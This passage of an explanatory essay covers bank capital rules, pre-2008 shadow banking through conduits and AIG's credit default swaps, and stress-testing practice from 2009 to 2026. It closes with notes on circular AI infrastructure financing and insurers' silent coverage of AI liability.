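A bank that gives up its internal models doesn't necessarily have to hold more capital. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that the 2023 proposal would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16% for the banks affected, and the 2024 version by 9% for the largest. The OCC (2026) said the current proposals would modestly reduce requirements for large banks. Those banks still wanted changes, according to Reuters' *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026). The final vote, expected on 10 December, covers both these credit rules and the trading rules.

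American regulators have already loosened the leverage ratio for the biggest banks. The requirement used to be 5% for the whole group and 6% for its insured banks. Under a rule that took effect in April 2026, it is 3% plus an addition that depends on how much damage the bank's failure would do, capped at a total of 4% for the insured banks. This reduced the capital requirement by less than 2% for the groups but by more than a quarter for the insured banks. Mondaq's *FRB, FDIC, OCC and NCUA Testify at Congressional Oversight Hearings* describes the aim as making the ratio a backstop, so that the risk-weighted rules would normally be stricter. Small banks can choose a simple leverage ratio instead of risk weights. Regulators had proposed cutting that ratio from 9% to 8%, and the Federal Reserve and other agencies finalised changes in April 2026.

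Supporters of loosening the rule argued that it discouraged big banks from holding US government bonds, because a leverage ratio requires as much capital for them as for any other asset. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*, reported that Bowman said in October that banks were using the extra room to hold more of these bonds. That is probably better than a rush into risky loans. But government bonds lose value when interest rates rise, as Silicon Valley Bank found in 2023, and their risk weight of zero reflects only the chance of default.

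The March proposals deal with part of this problem. Banks with between $100 billion and $700 billion of assets would have to subtract from their capital most unrealised losses on bonds they might sell. This requirement would phase in over five years. Losses on bonds that a bank says it will hold to maturity, which were Silicon Valley Bank's main problem, would still not count.

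## How did risk build up outside the rules before 2008?

A bank's capital requirement covers only the risks its supervisor counts. Before 2008, banks moved hundreds of billions of dollars of assets into separate companies whose risks supervisors mostly didn't count, but promised to bear most of the losses themselves. This was part of shadow banking, the funding of long-term loans with short-term borrowing, as banks do, but outside the regulatory perimeter (the boundary of what a set of rules covers). Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, cite an estimate that shadow banking grew from almost nothing in 1980 to between $15 trillion and $20 trillion by 2008.

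### From a mortgage to a money market fund

An American lender who made a risky mortgage in 2005 usually sold it to an investment bank. The bank pooled thousands of mortgages and sold securities that passed the borrowers' payments on to investors.

Issuers divided mortgage-backed securities into tranches, which took losses in a fixed order. Suppose a pool of $100 million in mortgages backs a junior tranche of $20 million and a senior tranche of $80 million. If a quarter of the mortgages default and the lender recovers half of what those borrowers owed, the pool loses $12.5 million, and the junior tranche absorbs all of it. The senior investors lose nothing until losses exceed $20 million. Because of this protection, rating agencies often gave senior tranches their top rating, AAA.

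Banks also pooled riskier tranches from many deals into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and divided the CDOs into tranches too. Suppose a CDO holds equal amounts of 100 tranches, each with a 5% chance of becoming worthless. The senior 80% of the CDO loses money only if more than 20 tranches fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 50 million. If the tranches all depend on national house prices and fail together, the chance is one in 20.

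Many of these securities ended up in conduits, companies that banks set up only to hold assets. A conduit bought assets that took three to five years to pay off. It paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which is debt that usually came due within 30 days. The buyers were mainly money market funds, where people and companies keep spare cash. Conduits had $650 billion of this paper outstanding in January 2004 and $1.3 trillion in July 2007, when the market for it was bigger than the market for US Treasury bills.

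Investment banks used another form of short-term funding, the repurchase agreement, or repo. In a repo, a firm sells a security and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a loan with the security as collateral, like the loans LTCM relied on.

### Why conduits needed so little capital

Money market funds wanted safe investments, so the bank behind each conduit usually guaranteed the conduit's commercial paper. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to repay investors whatever happened to the assets, and American regulators required as much capital as if the bank owned the assets. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to repay investors only if the assets weren't in default. Regulators treated liquidity guarantees as protection against a temporary shortage of cash and at first required no capital for them.

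Acharya and colleagues explain that banks defined default so that it almost never applied before the paper came due. The definition might depend on a rating downgrade or on the share of borrowers who had fallen behind, both of which were slow to register losses, while the paper came due within weeks. Investors could therefore get their money back from the bank before the assets were officially in default. About 61% of conduit paper had a liquidity guarantee at the start of 2007.

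The table shows how much capital an American bank needed from 2004 for $100 million of mortgage risk, based on the 8% rule from the previous section and the 20% risk weight for top-rated securities.

| How the bank held the risk | Capital, $ million |
|---|---|
| Mortgages on its own balance sheet | 4.0 |
| AAA securities on its own balance sheet | 1.6 |
| AAA securities in a conduit, with a liquidity guarantee | 0.16 |

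The last figure is a tenth of the one above it because of a decision regulators made in July 2004. The energy company Enron had hidden debts in vehicles similar to conduits. After it collapsed in 2001, the body that sets American accounting standards told banks to put conduits on their balance sheets. Four banking regulators then let banks leave those assets out of their risk-weighted capital calculations, and required capital for only 10% of the amount covered by a liquidity guarantee. The amount of conduit paper had stopped growing while the rules were unsettled, and it began growing again after the decision.

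Citigroup's conduits had issued $93 billion of commercial paper by January 2007, about as much as its $91 billion of Tier 1 capital. ABN Amro, a Dutch bank, had $69 billion in conduits and $31 billion of Tier 1 capital, so a 5% loss on the conduits' assets would have cost it about 11% of that capital. Seven of the ten largest sponsors were European banks, most of which did not have to meet a leverage ratio.

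### A run without depositors

On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's main rate. Many money market funds stopped buying new paper when their old paper came due. The amount outstanding fell to $833 billion by December.

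This works like a bank run, except that investors only have to stop buying new paper. A conduit with $10 billion of 30-day paper coming due evenly must repay about $333 million a day. If nobody buys new paper, its sponsor has to find $7 billion within three weeks. Each investor has a reason to leave early, as in Diamond's example, and deposit insurance doesn't cover any of them.

Repo lenders can run on a borrower by asking for more collateral. Suppose an investment bank owns $100 billion of mortgage securities and has borrowed $95 billion against them. If its lenders will now lend only $80 billion, it has to find $15 billion elsewhere or sell securities, and those sales push down the price of other borrowers' collateral.

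The banks had moved assets into conduits outside the capital rules, but their guarantees left them with the risk. Acharya and colleagues found that every investor with a liquidity guarantee was repaid, and that only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. Assuming loss rates of 5% to 15%, they estimate that banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion on conduit assets.

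### AIG's capital relief for European banks

American International Group (AIG) was an insurer with $1.06 trillion of assets. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, which work much like insurance on a bond or loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller makes up the loss if the borrower defaults. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) reports that AIG had sold swaps on $527 billion of debt by the end of 2007.

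Most of these swaps, covering $379 billion of company loans and good-quality mortgages, helped European banks reduce their capital requirements. For example, a bank with $1 billion of company loans needed $80 million of capital. If it bought protection from AIG's French bank, it could use the 20% risk weight for claims on banks, which cut its requirement to $16 million. On these weights, AIG's swaps would have saved its customers roughly $18 billion of capital. The loans were fairly safe, and AIG recorded a loss of $379 million on this business in 2008, or 0.1% of the amount covered.

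The dangerous swaps covered $78 billion of CDOs, many of which contained subprime mortgages, loans to people with weak credit. At the end of 2005, AIG decided to stop selling these swaps, but it completed deals already under way. The managers of some CDOs could also replace old mortgages with new ones, including the especially bad loans of 2006 and 2007.

AIG thought of this as insurance against default, and expected almost no defaults. In August 2007 the head of Financial Products, Joseph Cassano, said he couldn't imagine a reasonable scenario in which AIG would be "losing one dollar in any of those transactions", a remark the Lowy Institute treats as typical of the hubris before the crisis. But many of the contracts also required AIG to hand over collateral when the market price of the CDOs fell, even if no one had defaulted. Goldman Sachs, which had bought $17 billion of cover, could ask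 for collateral after a 4% fall while AIG Financial Products kept its AA rating. Other buyers had to wait for an 8% fall. These thresholds could shrink or disappear if AIG's rating dropped, so AIG could owe more collateral just as lenders were losing trust in it.

### The securities its life insurers lent

AIG made a second bet on house prices through its life insurers' bond lending. It lent the bonds to banks and brokers, usually for a month, and received cash as collateral. A securities lender normally puts this cash in safe, short-term investments, because it has to give the cash back when the borrower returns the bond. At the end of 2007, AIG had invested 65% of the cash in assets sensitive to house prices and mortgage defaults.

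Suppose AIG received $100 million, put $65 million in mortgage securities and kept the rest in assets that held their value. If the mortgage securities fell by half, AIG would have only $67.5 million to repay $100 million. The banks and brokers would have the same reason as depositors in a bank run to rush to get their money back.

This programme grew from less than $30 billion at the end of 2003 to $88 billion in late 2007. AIG expanded the programme's mortgage investments after 2005, just as Financial Products was trying to stop adding to its own. The programme lost about $21 billion in 2008. McDonald and Paulson found that, without the rescue, eight of the eleven largest AIG life insurers in the programme would have ended the year with negative capital. AIG Annuity, a Texas company that had lent out 40% of its assets, would have been $2.8 billion short.

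### September 2008 and the rescue

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and the three main rating agencies downgraded AIG the same day. The table shows the effect on AIG's CDO swaps.

| $ billion | 12 September | 15 September |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral that buyers had demanded | 23.4 | 32.0 |
| Collateral that AIG had handed over | 18.9 | 19.6 |
| Shortfall | 4.5 | 12.4 |

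Firms that had borrowed securities from AIG also took back $5.2 billion of cash that day. AIG couldn't sell its mortgage securities at an acceptable price, and nobody would lend it enough.

On 16 September, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion for two years, at an interest rate 8.5 percentage points above what banks charged each other. In return, the government took a 79.9% stake in the company. Later loans, purchases and Treasury investments raised the total available to $182.3 billion.

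The New York Fed set up two companies to take over the worst assets. One paid $20.5 billion for mortgage securities from the lending programme, about half their face value. The other bought the CDOs that AIG had insured, which ended the swaps. The banks that had bought this protection received the full face value of about $62 billion, including the collateral they already held. McDonald and Paulson argue that the rescue was worth only about $17.7 billion to AIG's swap customers, which was the amount of collateral AIG paid them after the rescue. The customers would have kept the earlier collateral in a bankruptcy, and they sold the CDOs at roughly market value. Still, they took no loss on protection that AIG couldn't have honoured without the rescue.

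The effects of an AIG bankruptcy are harder to estimate. The six banks with the largest shortfalls were owed about $10 billion, and none would have lost more than 8% of its shareholders' capital. But to return to their previous leverage by selling assets, the six would have had to sell about $312 billion worth in a collapsing market. Investors also didn't know which banks AIG owed money to, so they might have pulled back from all of them.

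The two companies sold their assets by 2012 or so for a combined gain of $9.5 billion. AIG was still wrong that the assets were safe, even if the gain seems to support its claim that it faced only a temporary fall in prices. By October 2014 the CDOs had lost 12% of their original face value and the other mortgage securities 5%, with about a third of the principal still to be repaid. Eventual losses were much smaller than the prices of late 2008 implied, but AIG couldn't have waited to find that out because, like LTCM, it had promised to pay cash when prices moved against it.

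### Who supervised AIG

| Part of AIG | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Parent company, including Financial Products | Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator of savings banks |
| American insurance companies | Insurance regulators of individual states |
| The French bank that sold capital-relief swaps | French banking supervisor |
| The market for credit default swaps | Nobody, since a law passed in 2000 had largely exempted it |

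The Office of Thrift Supervision supervised AIG because AIG owned a small savings bank. It could examine AIG's Financial Products unit, but it had little experience with anything so complicated. Its acting director told the Senate in March 2009 that the office should have stopped AIG sooner from selling swaps on mortgage CDOs.

State regulators could see that the life insurers were lending out bonds. By their own account, they had pressed AIG to reduce the programme, which shrank to $70 billion by mid-2008. But each regulator oversaw only the insurers in its own state, and a separate AIG company that wasn't an insurer invested the cash collateral. No supervisor had worked out how much cash AIG would need across the two businesses if house prices fell and its rating dropped in the same week.

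Investors had even less chance of working this out. AIG's 2006 annual report disclosed $484 billion of swaps without a breakdown, and the company didn't publicly mention the ones covering mortgage CDOs until 9 August 2007, the day the run on conduits began. A swap seller takes on the same risk as someone who borrows money to buy the bond that the swap covers, so the swaps can be treated as assets bought with debt. Adding them to AIG's balance sheet raises its assets from 11 to about 16 times its capital.

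### Were the rules to blame?

One explanation of the crisis is that capital rules pushed risk to places where the rules didn't apply. Conduits are the best evidence for this. Acharya and colleagues found that large banks with less capital relative to their assets were more likely to use paper with liquidity guarantees, which saved capital. They found no such pattern for paper with guarantees that didn't save capital in the same way. Spain and Portugal didn't let banks save capital with liquidity guarantees, and their banks sponsored no conduits. This shows that the rules affected where banks put risk, but not that stricter rules would have prevented a crisis. Spanish savings banks later failed in large numbers because of ordinary property loans on their own balance sheets.

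Others put more blame on supervisors who had the powers they needed. The 2004 decision supports this view, since regulators knew what conduits were for. The rating agency Moody's had explained in a 2003 publication that a bank could use a conduit to finance its customers without holding extra capital. Most members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, concluded in 2011 that the crisis was avoidable and that regulators had failed to use their authority. Three dissenting members replied that countries with quite different regulators had similar crises, and put more weight on a worldwide credit boom.

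The dissenters have a point, because banks covered by the rules made the same mistake about house prices. McDonald and Paulson calculate that property made up 24% of AIG's assets once its swaps are included, compared with 21% at Citigroup and 32% at Bank of America. Citigroup and the other sponsors also kept the risk of their conduits, which suggests they didn't expect the assets to collapse, unless they were counting on a rescue.

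But a shared mistake doesn't have to cause a banking crisis. When technology shares crashed between 2000 and 2002, investors lost trillions of dollars but few banks failed, because most shareholders hadn't bought the shares with overnight loans. Before 2008, so many firms bought mortgage securities because they were wrong about house prices, but the losses caused runs because the firms had thin capital and short-term funding. Regulators could have required more capital and longer-term funding without knowing that house prices would fall.

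### What changed afterwards

New accounting standards in 2010 put most conduits on banks' balance sheets, and American regulators ended the exemption from capital requirements. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision.

Congress also required firms to clear standard swaps centrally. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade, so that each deals only with the clearing house. It collects collateral from each firm at the start, and more every day that prices move against that firm. Under these rules AIG couldn't have let losses reach a 4% or 8% threshold before posting collateral, and it would probably have found the business too expensive long before 2008. Its CDO swaps were too unusual for a clearing house to handle, but regulators later imposed collateral rules on uncleared swaps too. But a clearing house itself needs careful supervision, since its failure would affect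 everyone who uses it.

In the most direct response to AIG, the 2010 law created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of American regulators that can designate a firm outside banking as systemically important and place it under Federal Reserve supervision. The council designated AIG, the insurer Prudential and the lender GE Capital in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in 2014. GE Capital sold most of its business and had its designation removed in 2016. MetLife won a court case against its own designation the same year. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, and it has designated no firm in over a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

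The council may never designate another nonbank firm. In March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose restoring most of its 2019 guidance, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). That guidance favours addressing risky activities across an industry before designating individual firms. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026) says the change would make it nearly impossible for the Federal Reserve to take over supervision of such firms. The council discussed designation again in July, according to Newsroom America.

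Looking at activities is reasonable, because a rule that covers only named firms gives their competitors an advantage and a reason to take over the business. Rules that applied only to the largest AI developers could have the same effect. But AIG's trouble came from combining two activities in one company. The 2019 guidance also told the council to consider how likely a firm was to get into serious difficulty. In 2006 AIG had an AA rating and record profits, so it would have looked like one of the firms least in need of supervision.

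### Lending outside the banks in 2026

Financial firms other than banks held $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51% of the world's financial assets, according to the Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates regulators internationally. Their assets grew twice as fast as banks' that year. Pension funds and ordinary investment funds, which can't suffer the kind of run that conduits did, hold much of this total. The board's narrower measure, which counts only firms that could pose bank-like risks, was $76.3 trillion.

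One fast-growing part is private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies. The Financial Stability Board (2026) puts it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Capital rules give banks a reason to lend to these funds rather than directly to companies. A bank normally needs $8 million of capital for a $100 million loan to a company. If a fund makes the loan instead and borrows $60 million of it from a bank, the bank's loan may qualify for a 20% risk weight, in which case the bank needs less than $1 million of capital. Part of this reduction is justified, because the fund's investors bear the first $40 million of losses. They also usually can't demand their money back at short notice, which makes private credit safer than a conduit, though funds that let investors withdraw are becoming more popular.

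Nobody knows how much banks have lent this way. Regulators can identify about $220 billion of credit lines to private credit funds, while commercial estimates range from $270 billion to $500 billion. The Financial Stability Board also warns about synthetic risk transfers, in which a bank keeps its loans but pays investors to take some of the losses, and so needs less capital. AIG sold similar protection. Unlike AIG, investors in these transfers usually put up their money in advance, as they do for a catastrophe bond, so they can't fail to pay. But if they borrowed that money from banks, some of the risk returns to the banking system. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) examines how far euro area banks rely on these investors.

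Life insurers have also moved risk abroad. In funded reinsurance, an insurer that has promised to pay pensions passes the premium to a reinsurer, often in Bermuda, which invests it and covers the payments. Foreign rules may let the reinsurer hold less capital or value the promise at a higher interest rate, which can greatly reduce the recorded value of payments due in 40 years, as the Solvency II example showed. Why Media reports that British insurers have increased their exposure to private markets, often through these arrangements. If the reinsurer fails, the insurer still owes the pensions and gets back whatever assets the reinsurer had set aside as collateral, which may include private loans that are hard to sell in a recession.

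### Borrowing to build AI

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited forecasts of more than $5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure over five years, about half of it funded with outside money, mostly debt. By November 2026, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that it makes stress in one market more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than double last year's amount. These companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion.

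Circular financing means that money returns to the company it came from. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker records $10 billion of sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything yet. The European Central Bank says such deals make it hard to judge how much real demand there is.

The off-balance-sheet part looks more like a conduit. A separate company might borrow $10 billion to build a data centre and lease it to a cloud company, which promises that the lenders will recover at least $8 billion if it ends the lease early. If weak demand for AI leads the cloud company to end the lease, and the data centre then sells for only $5 billion, the cloud company owes the lenders $3 billion and they lose the other $2 billion. The cloud company would probably have to pay on several such guarantees at once, while its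 own income was falling.

The comparison with 2007 is imperfect because cloud companies have large profits from other businesses, and much of this debt lasts for years, so lenders can't refuse to renew it next month. The Bank also found that recent swings in AI share prices had done little damage to other markets. But it can't easily measure who would bear the losses in a larger fall. A life insurer, for example, might own a data centre's bonds, invest in a private credit fund that lent to the same project, and hold shares in the cloud company that guaranteed it.

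## What do stress tests add when probabilities are unreliable?

A stress test calculates what a chosen bad scenario would do to a firm. It doesn't need the scenario's probability, though someone still has to judge which scenarios are worth testing. For example, a supervisor can work out what a crash in AI shares would do to each bank, even though nobody knows how likely a crash is. Banks and insurers use three main kinds of stress test.

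| Exercise | Who chooses the events | Question | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory stress test | The supervisor | How much capital would be left after this scenario? | The firm has to raise capital or pay out less to shareholders |
| Reverse stress test | The firm | What could make the firm fail? | The firm changes its business or prepares a response |
| Own risk and solvency assessment | An insurer's board | Is the required capital enough for this insurer's risks and plans? | The board adds capital or changes its plans, and the supervisor can demand extra capital |

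### The American test of 2009

In early 2009, investors couldn't tell which big American banks would survive a deeper recession, so they avoided all of them. The Federal Reserve and other regulators tested the 19 largest, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets.

The supervisors' "more adverse" scenario assumed a longer and deeper recession than most forecasters expected. Unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010, and house prices would fall 22% in the first year and 7% in the second. Supervisors gave the banks a range of loss rates for each kind of loan, such as 21% to 28% over two years for subprime mortgages. The banks estimated their losses, and supervisors checked those figures against independent benchmarks before settling on their own estimates.

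The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) estimated the losses at about $600 billion over two years. Loan losses would reach 9.1% of all loans, a higher rate than in the 1930s. The banks had already recorded $64 billion of the total on loans they acquired in mergers, and profits and other resources would absorb another $363 billion, leaving about $172 billion to come out of capital. The table shows the approximate effect on the 19 banks combined, ignoring taxes and dividends.

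| % of risk-weighted assets | Before | After the scenario | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 capital | 10.7 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Common equity within Tier 1 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 4 |

The banks had enough capital in total, but too little of it was common equity, which absorbs losses first. Ten of the 19 fell short, by a total of $185 billion. Asset sales, conversions of other capital into common equity and good profits in early 2009 had covered $110 billion of this by the time the results came out in May. The ten banks had six months to raise the remaining $75 billion. By November they had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Dallas Fed (2009). Nine raised what they needed from private investors, and the lender GMAC got it from the Treasury.

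Supervisors normally keep a bank's examination results secret, but this time they published their method and each bank's figures. Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, worked at the Treasury at the time and recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that bank share prices recovered after the announcement and that the cost of insuring against a bank's default fell back to its level before the worst of the crisis. Bankers, rating agencies and regulators also told GAO that publication had strengthened confidence (*Troubled Asset Relief Program*, 2010).

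The effect of publication is hard to separate from that of public money, because the government was also guaranteeing bank debt and the Treasury had promised to supply any capital that a bank couldn't raise. Barr agrees that this backstop played a big role. Share prices around the announcement give better evidence that investors learned something from the results. Donald Morgan and two colleagues at the New York Fed found that investors had mostly guessed which banks would fall short but not by how much, and that banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls lost value.

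Critics had called the scenario too mild, and unemployment in 2009 was higher than assumed, at 9.3%. But house prices fell much less than assumed. GAO found that the banks lost 1.9% on ordinary mortgages that year, compared with about 4% if the two-year estimate is split evenly. The scenario was a poor forecast, but it showed which banks had too little common equity.

### European banks that passed and then failed

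In July 2010, European supervisors tested 91 banks and found only seven short of capital, by a total of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed. Four months later, Ireland needed an €85 billion international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses.

A second test in July 2011 was similarly reassuring about Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank. Its core capital ratio in the adverse scenario was 10.4%, more than twice the pass mark of 5%. Governments had to break Dexia up less than three months later.

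Both tests left out a default by a European government, the event investors feared most. The 2010 test applied losses only to the government bonds in banks' trading books, although banks held most of their bonds elsewhere. Dexia also depended heavily on short-term borrowing, and a test of its capital couldn't show whether lenders would keep renewing those loans.

Supervisors may have had a reason to avoid harsher scenarios. GAO reports a concern that publishing bad results could start runs on the weaker banks if there was no public money to support them. The US Treasury had that money ready in 2009, but several European governments were struggling to borrow.

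### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank for technology companies, grew from $71 billion of assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of its customers' money into long-term government-backed bonds. It would have taken its first Federal Reserve stress test in 2024 under the rules for fast-growing banks, but it failed in March 2023.

An earlier test probably wouldn't have caught Silicon Valley Bank's problem, because the Federal Reserve's 2022 scenario was a deep recession in which interest rates stayed very low. The bank planned to hold $91 billion of its bonds to maturity, and their value would fall by about 6% for each percentage point that rates rose. In the year before the bank failed, the Federal Reserve raised its main rate by 4.5 points. By the end of 2022 these bonds were worth $15 billion less than their recorded value, and the bank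 had only $16 billion of capital.

A scenario with rising rates could still have left out this loss unless it also assumed that withdrawals would force the bank to sell the bonds. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling other bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and asked for another $100 billion the day after. More than 90% of deposits were above the insured limit, which gave customers good reason to withdraw quickly.

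The bank's managers had some warning. The Federal Reserve's review found that when the bank's models showed too much interest-rate risk, managers changed the models' assumptions instead of reducing the risk. JPMorgan's London office did much the same with its value-at-risk model in 2012.

### Working back from failure

A reverse stress test of Silicon Valley Bank would have started from the bank's collapse and worked back to what could force it to sell its bonds. British regulators have required large banks and insurers to run these tests since 2010.

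Suppose an insurer has €100 million of capital. Its managers first define failure. They expect brokers to stop recommending the company if its capital falls below €40 million, so losing €60 million in a year would end the business while it was still solvent. They then list events that could cause large losses.

| Event | Cost, € million |
|---|---|
| A severe storm, after payments from reinsurers | 25 |
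| The main reinsurer can't pay its share of the storm losses | 50 |
| The home government's bonds lose a fifth of their value | 30 |
| Old claims cost more than expected | 20 |

No single event costs as much as €60 million, but two combinations each cost €75 million. One is the storm and the reinsurer's failure, and the other is the storm, the fall in bonds and the old claims.

The managers next ask how each combination could happen. A reinsurer that covers many insurers on the same coast might fail because of the storm, so the storm alone could cause the first combination. The second is less worrying, though still possible, because it needs a storm in the same year as some separate trouble, such as a government debt crisis that also brings high inflation.

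Finally, the managers could limit each reinsurer to a fifth of the cover. One reinsurer's failure would then cost €25 million instead of €50 million, and the insurer would survive with a total loss of €50 million. The insurer would still fail if the storm ruined two reinsurers, so the managers might also ask reinsurers to set aside collateral. For the second combination, they could arrange in advance for an investor to provide €25 million of new capital after a large loss.

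The managers could find these combinations without probabilities, which helps because the probabilities are so uncertain. Suppose the storm has a 1% chance each year and the reinsurer fails in one year out of 1,000. If the two are independent, they happen together once in 100,000 years. If the storm gives the reinsurer a 20% chance of failing, they happen together once in 500 years. A model could produce either figure, but the insurer has the same weakness in both cases. Rough probabilities become useful later, when the managers decide how much protection to buy.

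The method can find combinations only among events that someone has listed. It also takes much more work as the list grows, since 20 events can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

### What 110 banks found when they tried it

In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) asked 110 banks to describe a geopolitical crisis that would reduce their main capital ratio by at least three percentage points. The exercise was milder than a true reverse stress test, because the ratio averages about 16% and most banks would survive such a fall. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) found that most banks had connected events to losses sensibly, but it also found several weaknesses.

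Some banks used crude methods to estimate the losses a crisis would cause. Some needed extreme shocks to reach the target three-point loss of capital, which could mean that they were very safe or that their models were too insensitive to shocks. Several expected little trouble with funding even after losing that much capital, which is hard to believe after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

The banks' rescue plans were also too similar. About 59% would cut dividends or other payouts, 40% would sell loans or other assets, and 22% would issue shares or seek new capital. Each plan looks reasonable for one bank, but buyers and investors would be scarce if dozens of banks sought them in the same month. The hypothetical insurer would also find investors scarce if it waited until after the storm to look for one.

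About a quarter of the banks included a Middle East conflict that closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route. Pielichata (2026), in *Crisis?*, criticised the exercise for missing the Hormuz crisis and noted that some banks had concentrated on tariffs. The ECB replied in its report that it had asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank, not the most likely one. That is a fair defence, provided the banks that left out Hormuz had considered some other disruption to energy supplies.

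The ECB didn't turn the results directly into capital requirements, but a poor exercise can count against a bank's governance in its annual review, which can raise the bank's requirement.

### The board's own assessment

EU insurers must carry out an own risk and solvency assessment at least once a year, and again whenever their risks change significantly. The board's main task in the assessment is to compare the insurer's actual risks with the assumptions behind the 1-in-200 capital requirement. The standard formula is based on a typical European insurer, so it can be badly wrong for an unusual one.

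For example, the formula requires no capital against an EU government defaulting on bonds in its own currency. The invented insurer holds €150 million of its home government's bonds, and its reverse stress test showed that a loss of confidence in that government could cost it €30 million. The board has to decide in its own assessment whether this risk is acceptable. It might buy other countries' bonds as well, or hold an extra €30 million of capital.

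The board also has to look beyond the next year. Suppose the insurer's capital requirement is €60 million and its business plan would increase the requirement by 30% a year. In three years it would reach €132 million, more than the €100 million of capital the insurer has now. The insurer would need to raise money, keep more of its profits or grow more slowly.

The assessment doesn't set a capital requirement, but the insurer must report the results to its supervisor, who can require extra capital if the standard formula fits the company badly. The main weakness is that the people judging the risks may be the ones causing them, since many insurers fail through bad management. A weak board will probably write a weak assessment, though even that may help the supervisor notice that the board doesn't understand its own business.

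### Should banks know the scenario in advance?

Since 2020, the Federal Reserve's annual stress test has determined part of the capital that American banks must hold. If a bank's capital ratio would fall from 12% to 9% in the test's scenario, and it plans to pay dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets over a year, it needs a buffer of 3.5% on top of its minimum requirement. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, each percentage point equals $10 billion of capital.

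Banks complained that they couldn't plan for a requirement based on models they couldn't fully see, and their trade associations sued in December 2024. They argued that publishing the models and scenarios for comment would make the test fairer and more accurate. Outsiders can find mistakes that Federal Reserve staff miss.

Barr compares this to handing out exam questions early. In the late 2010s, some banks bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a recession like the one in the test. The contracts cut the banks' projected losses by billions of dollars but would have become too expensive to renew once a real recession began. Barr also expects banks to object to models that overstate their risk and keep quiet about those that understate it, so each round of comments would weaken the test.

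The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac show how a stress test can miss risk when it isn't updated. Their regulator had to publish its test as a formal rule and didn't re-estimate the model as mortgage lending changed. Both companies passed comfortably before the 2008 financial crisis, then needed about $190 billion of public money.

The banks largely won the argument. The Federal Reserve published its proposed 2026 scenarios in October 2025 and changed them little before the test. In February 2026 it also decided to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models that took account of public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). On 30 September it approved permanent changes by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), with Barr voting against. It will now ask for comments every year on the scenarios and on major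 model changes.

Starting in 2028, the buffer will also depend on the average of the last two tests. According to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the Federal Reserve expects its changes to make requirements about 50% less volatile without altering their overall level much. Averaging alone could do this, because when a new result replaces the one from two years ago, the average moves by half the difference between them. But averaging also delays increases in the buffer. If a bank's projected loss rises from three percentage points to five, its buffer rises by only one point in the first year.

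Secrecy is less valuable if supervisors keep choosing the same kind of scenario. Silicon Valley Bank would probably have passed a secret test based on a recession with low interest rates. Barr would instead set the buffers by ordinary regulation and use stress tests to explore several different scenarios, which supervisors could change quickly. This seems better suited to risks that nobody can estimate well, but it depends on supervisors acting on what they find, and Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed.

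The Bank of England has moved partly in this direction. In 2025 it went from testing the largest banks' capital every year to testing it every two years, which leaves more time to study other risks. It publishes the scenario before the test, but its 2025 scenario combined a deep recession with a rise in its main interest rate to 8%. In December 2025 it began an exercise on how private equity and private credit funds, and the banks that lend to them, would respond to a severe shock.

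The Bank planned a less predictable exercise for general insurers in May 2026. Over three weeks, they would have to respond to each of a series of invented disasters before learning what came next.

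## Could insurance price and reduce catastrophic AI risk?

Insurers already carry a lot of AI risk, mostly unintentionally. A general liability policy pays when a business injures someone or damages their property, and most of these policies don't mention AI. If a company's AI system gives a customer dangerous advice and the customer sues, the insurer may have to pay, although it charged nothing for that risk. Insurers call this silent coverage, and they covered terrorism in much the same way until 2001.

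### What insurers cover and what they exclude

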